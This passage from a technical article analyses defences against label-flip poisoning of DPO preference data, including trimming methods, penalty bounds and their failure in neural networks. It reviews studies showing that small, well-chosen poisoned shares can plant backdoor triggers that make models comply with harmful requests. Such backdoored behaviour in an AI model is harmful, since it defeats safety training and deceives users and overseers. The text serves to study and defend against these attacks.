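The first method, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest impact scores and trains on the rest, without identifying which pairs the attacker altered. K is an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the pair ranked j, for j up to K, a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − j)/τ). With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top pair gets a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise to almost 1 at the cut-off. Soft-Trim-K approaches Trim-K as τ gets very small and ordinary DPO as τ gets very large.

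Either method can also include a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖w − w_ref‖². The main theorem then says that at every step of training, the weights on attacked data are within

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ)

of the weights that ordinary DPO, without a penalty, would have reached on the full clean data. Both runs start from the same weights and use the whole dataset at each step. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
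|---|---|
| Δ | Upper limit on how much the defence and the surviving flips together change the gradient |
| R | Distance from w_ref that neither run ever exceeds |
| μ | Lower limit on the curvature of the defended loss, without the penalty, within that distance |
| λ | Strength of the penalty, applied to the average loss |

For Trim-K with N pairs, let δ be the highest impact score left after trimming and S the sum of the deleted scores. Then

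Δ = (Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first part is the cost of deleting honest data, and the second is the largest possible effect of flips among the remaining pairs.

### When a stronger penalty lowers the bound

The bound is a weighted average of Δ/μ and R, with weights μ and λ:

(Δ + λR)/(μ + λ) = [μ · (Δ/μ) + λ · R]/(μ + λ).

Raising λ moves the bound towards R, so it lowers the bound only if Δ/μ exceeds R and raises it if Δ/μ is below R. The derivative with respect to λ, (μR − Δ)/(μ + λ)², gives the same condition. As λ grows, the bound tends to R, not zero.

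For example, with μ = 0.01 and R = 10:

| λ | Bound for Δ = 0.5 | Bound for Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 9.95 |

Unlike the bound from Yang and colleagues, the GBT limit goes to zero as the prior tightens, because it compares two runs of the same regularised method. Yang and colleagues compare the defended run with clean training that has no penalty, so their bound includes the effect of shrinkage. A very large λ holds the weights at w_ref, and the clean solution may be up to R away from w_ref.

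The theorem assumes that the runs stay within R of the reference, which already puts them within 2R of each other, so the bound is informative only when it is below 2R. In the main experiment, the clean run ended about 20 from the reference, so R is at least 20. With R = 20, 30% of the labels flipped and λ = 0.001, μ is tiny because the region includes weights at which some records are almost certain, and the bound is then at least about 20 + 430δ. It falls below 40 only if δ is under 0.05, which would mean that 70% of the pairs had impact scores under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 2. The theorem explains the defence's trade-off, but at this level of attack it probably guarantees nothing beyond what it assumes.

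### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A frozen text encoder supplied 384 features for each answer. They flipped 48,000 labels and measured the KL divergence between the clean policy (the probabilities a model assigns to its answers) and the trained one over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower divergence is better, but it measures closeness to clean DPO, not answer quality.

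They chose the labels to flip at random, by highest impact score, or to steer training towards weights on the opposite side of the reference from the clean solution. The defender knew the true number of flips, except in the column without an attack, where K was 0.

| Method | No attack | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
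| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best against the highest-impact flips, cutting the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is its ideal case, since the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes entirely from the lost training data.

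Trimming alone worsened the effect of the targeted attack, raising the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335. It deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, reducing their share of the training data from 30% to about 25%, and it also deleted 28,000 honest pairs with high impact. The penalty provided most of the protection. Adding trimming to it lowered the divergence from 0.1296 to 0.1176, or by 9.3%.

The penalty does harm when it isn't needed. Without an attack, it causes a divergence of 0.069, which is larger than the divergence that 30% random flips cause in undefended DPO. Under random flips, it more than doubles the damage. Overestimating K also causes divergence, which was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K on clean data with K still set to 48,000.

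Defences built for other problems did better in some tests. A correction designed for random label errors scored 0.010 under random flips, the best result for that condition, but 1.079 under the targeted attack, nearly four times worse than no defence. A method designed for differences between populations scored 0.103 under the targeted attack, slightly better than regularised trimming, but it also scored 0.096 with no attack.

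Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test, and smaller attacks change the verdict. They repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, adding HH-RLHF (comparisons of an assistant's answers) and UltraFeedback (comparisons based on AI ratings). They measured the divergence over only two candidate answers, so these numbers aren't comparable with those above. Each entry gives undefended DPO first and regularised Trim-K second:

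| Share flipped | Stanford Human Preferences | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015, 0.030 | 0.015, 0.039 | 0.010, 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035, 0.034 | 0.034, 0.048 | 0.024, 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076, 0.038 | 0.083, 0.066 | 0.049, 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110, 0.039 | 0.120, 0.071 | 0.071, 0.030 |

At 5%, the defence at least doubled the divergence on every dataset. By this measure, a developer who expects an attacker to control a few per cent of the labels would have done better without the defence.

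The theorem also requires K to be at least the true number of flips, but a smaller K sometimes works better in practice. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues chose whichever K kept the model closest to the clean policy on held-out prompts. Only 15 of the 36 chosen values met the theorem's condition. A real defender couldn't choose K this way because they would have no clean policy to compare with.

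### Where the proof fails for neural networks

In a neural network, the features themselves depend on the weights, so the margin m(w) is no longer linear in w. Along any direction in the space of weights, the curvature of one comparison's loss is

Φ''(m) · (slope of m)² + (Φ'(m) − r) · (curvature of m).

The first term is never negative. The second is zero for a linear model, but in a network it can have either sign, and if it is negative enough it outweighs the 1/σ² from the prior. The resilience proof fails at this step because, without positive curvature everywhere, a small gradient no longer means that a minimum is close. The loss can also have several minima.

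A toy network with two weights, u and v, shows how badly the guarantees can fail. Item b always scores 0, item c scores u, and item a scores u · v. Raters have compared a with b 100 times and always preferred a at full strength. Comparisons follow the uniform root law, with r_max = σ² = 1. Two positive weights fit these records exactly as well as two negative ones, so the loss has two equally deep minima.

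A single comparison between c and b breaks the tie. Changing its value from 0.01 to −0.01 moves c's score at the deeper minimum from about 9.6 to about −9.6. In the ordinary GBT model, the same change cannot move any score by more than 0.02. The jump grows without limit as more comparisons between a and b are added, so no constant that depends only on r_max and σ² can bound the effect of one edit.

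Real training may not make this jump. Gradient descent starts from particular weights and tends to settle in a nearby minimum, which may be the same one before and after a small edit to the data. But a guarantee that relies on this would have to cover the path of training as well as the loss.

The defence based on impact scores also becomes unreliable. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, but in a network these gradients change during training, so a pair with a low impact score at the start can have a high one later.

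Yang and colleagues still tested the method on a small network with eight hidden units on top of frozen features. With 30% of the labels flipped by a targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with the penalty and trimming. Recomputing the impact scores every 500 steps reduced it further, to 0.106. With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalty again did more harm than the attack. The results resemble those for the log-linear model, but the network is far smaller than a language model, and extending the guarantees beyond log-linear models remains future work.

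### What weight decay and a KL penalty replace

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights at each training step. In its simplest form it is the same as a Gaussian prior on the weights, so it adds 1/σ² to the curvature. This keeps the weights from growing without limit, but it does not ensure that the total curvature is positive. In the toy network, the curvature at u = v = 0 is about 1/σ² − 100 in the direction where both weights grow together, so it is negative unless σ² is 0.01 or less. With a prior that strong, a's score is practically zero, even though a won all 100 of its comparisons.

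A KL penalty restricts the model's behaviour instead of its weights. For a fixed reward model, the ideal policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(reward/β).

If poisoning changes no reward by more than ε, it changes no answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(2ε/β). The KL penalty therefore limits changes to the policy only when changes to the rewards are limited, and neural reward models have no such limit. The KL divergence that developers monitor is an average over prompts, so it can stay small even if the model changes completely on a few rare prompts.

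DPO's loss has no separate KL term, and the reference model enters only through the scores. If every record for a prompt favours the same answer, the loss can keep falling as that answer's probability relative to its rival grows without limit. This is the same problem as with the unbeaten item. Even the log-linear version has no fixed minimum curvature unless the developer adds a quadratic penalty. Yang and colleagues show that, without curvature, a constant change in the gradient can push the weights by the same amount at every step, so the distance from clean training grows in proportion to the length of training.

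### How much poisoned data has been enough

*GREAT*, a 2025 paper on poisoned feedback, summarises earlier experiments in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the preference data was enough to steer a model. More recent tests show that the outcome depends heavily on which records are poisoned and on what else the attacker controls.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, flipped labels in a set of about 102,000 safety comparisons and trained reward models on the result. They either picked the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers or picked pairs at random, and then tested how often the reward model ranked answers correctly on questions about safety and in ordinary chat. For the smaller model, with a billion parameters, the scores out of 100 were:

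| Share flipped | Chosen pairs: safety | Chosen pairs: chat | Random pairs: safety | Random pairs: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 84.1 |

About 500 well-chosen flips lowered the safety score by nine points, while ten times as many random flips did not lower it. The damage did not show in the chat score. A model three times as large lost eight points at a flip rate of 0.5% and about 20 at 5%. All these models were trained with weight decay, though it was weak.

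Poison in one stage of training can also depend on poison in another. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. The attacker's aim was a backdoor, meaning that the model should comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The first column gives the poisoned share of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from sample answers:

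| Fine-tuning examples | Preference pairs | Method | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | DPO | Near zero |
| 0 | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 0 | Reward model | Near zero |
| 0 | 5% | Reward model | No meaningful success |
| 2% | 5% | Reward model | Backdoor works |

Someone who tested only the preference data for the reward model would have concluded that 5% poison was harmless. All the reward-model runs used the KL penalty, but it did not stop the combined attack.

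A larger share of poisoned pairs doesn't always have a larger effect. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers with a negative stance towards AI. The trained models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of these pairs, but expressed the stance in only a limited share of their answers to new prompts. One likely reason is that DPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, without necessarily making the preferred answer likely. The models' helpfulness scores on a standard benchmark still improved, by 18 percentage points for one model.

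Average error is a poor test for triggers because ordinary test prompts don't contain them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models that answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without poison, but followed a user's wrong suggestion almost every time the trigger was present. The poison was in supervised fine-tuning, but a test set without the trigger would also miss a backdoor from preference data. Searching for the exact trigger phrase may not be enough. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models also reacted to trigger variants they had never seen in training.

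The linear model shows why honest data offer so little protection here. Suppose one feature equals 1 for the attacker's preferred kind of answer to a prompt with the trigger, and 0 for everything else. Honest comparisons never involve this feature, so they add no curvature in its direction. With binary comparisons and σ² = 1, 100 poisoned pairs bring its weight to 2.24, which means a 99% preference for the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appears. The number of honest pairs does not affect this result, and the scores for ordinary prompts do not change.
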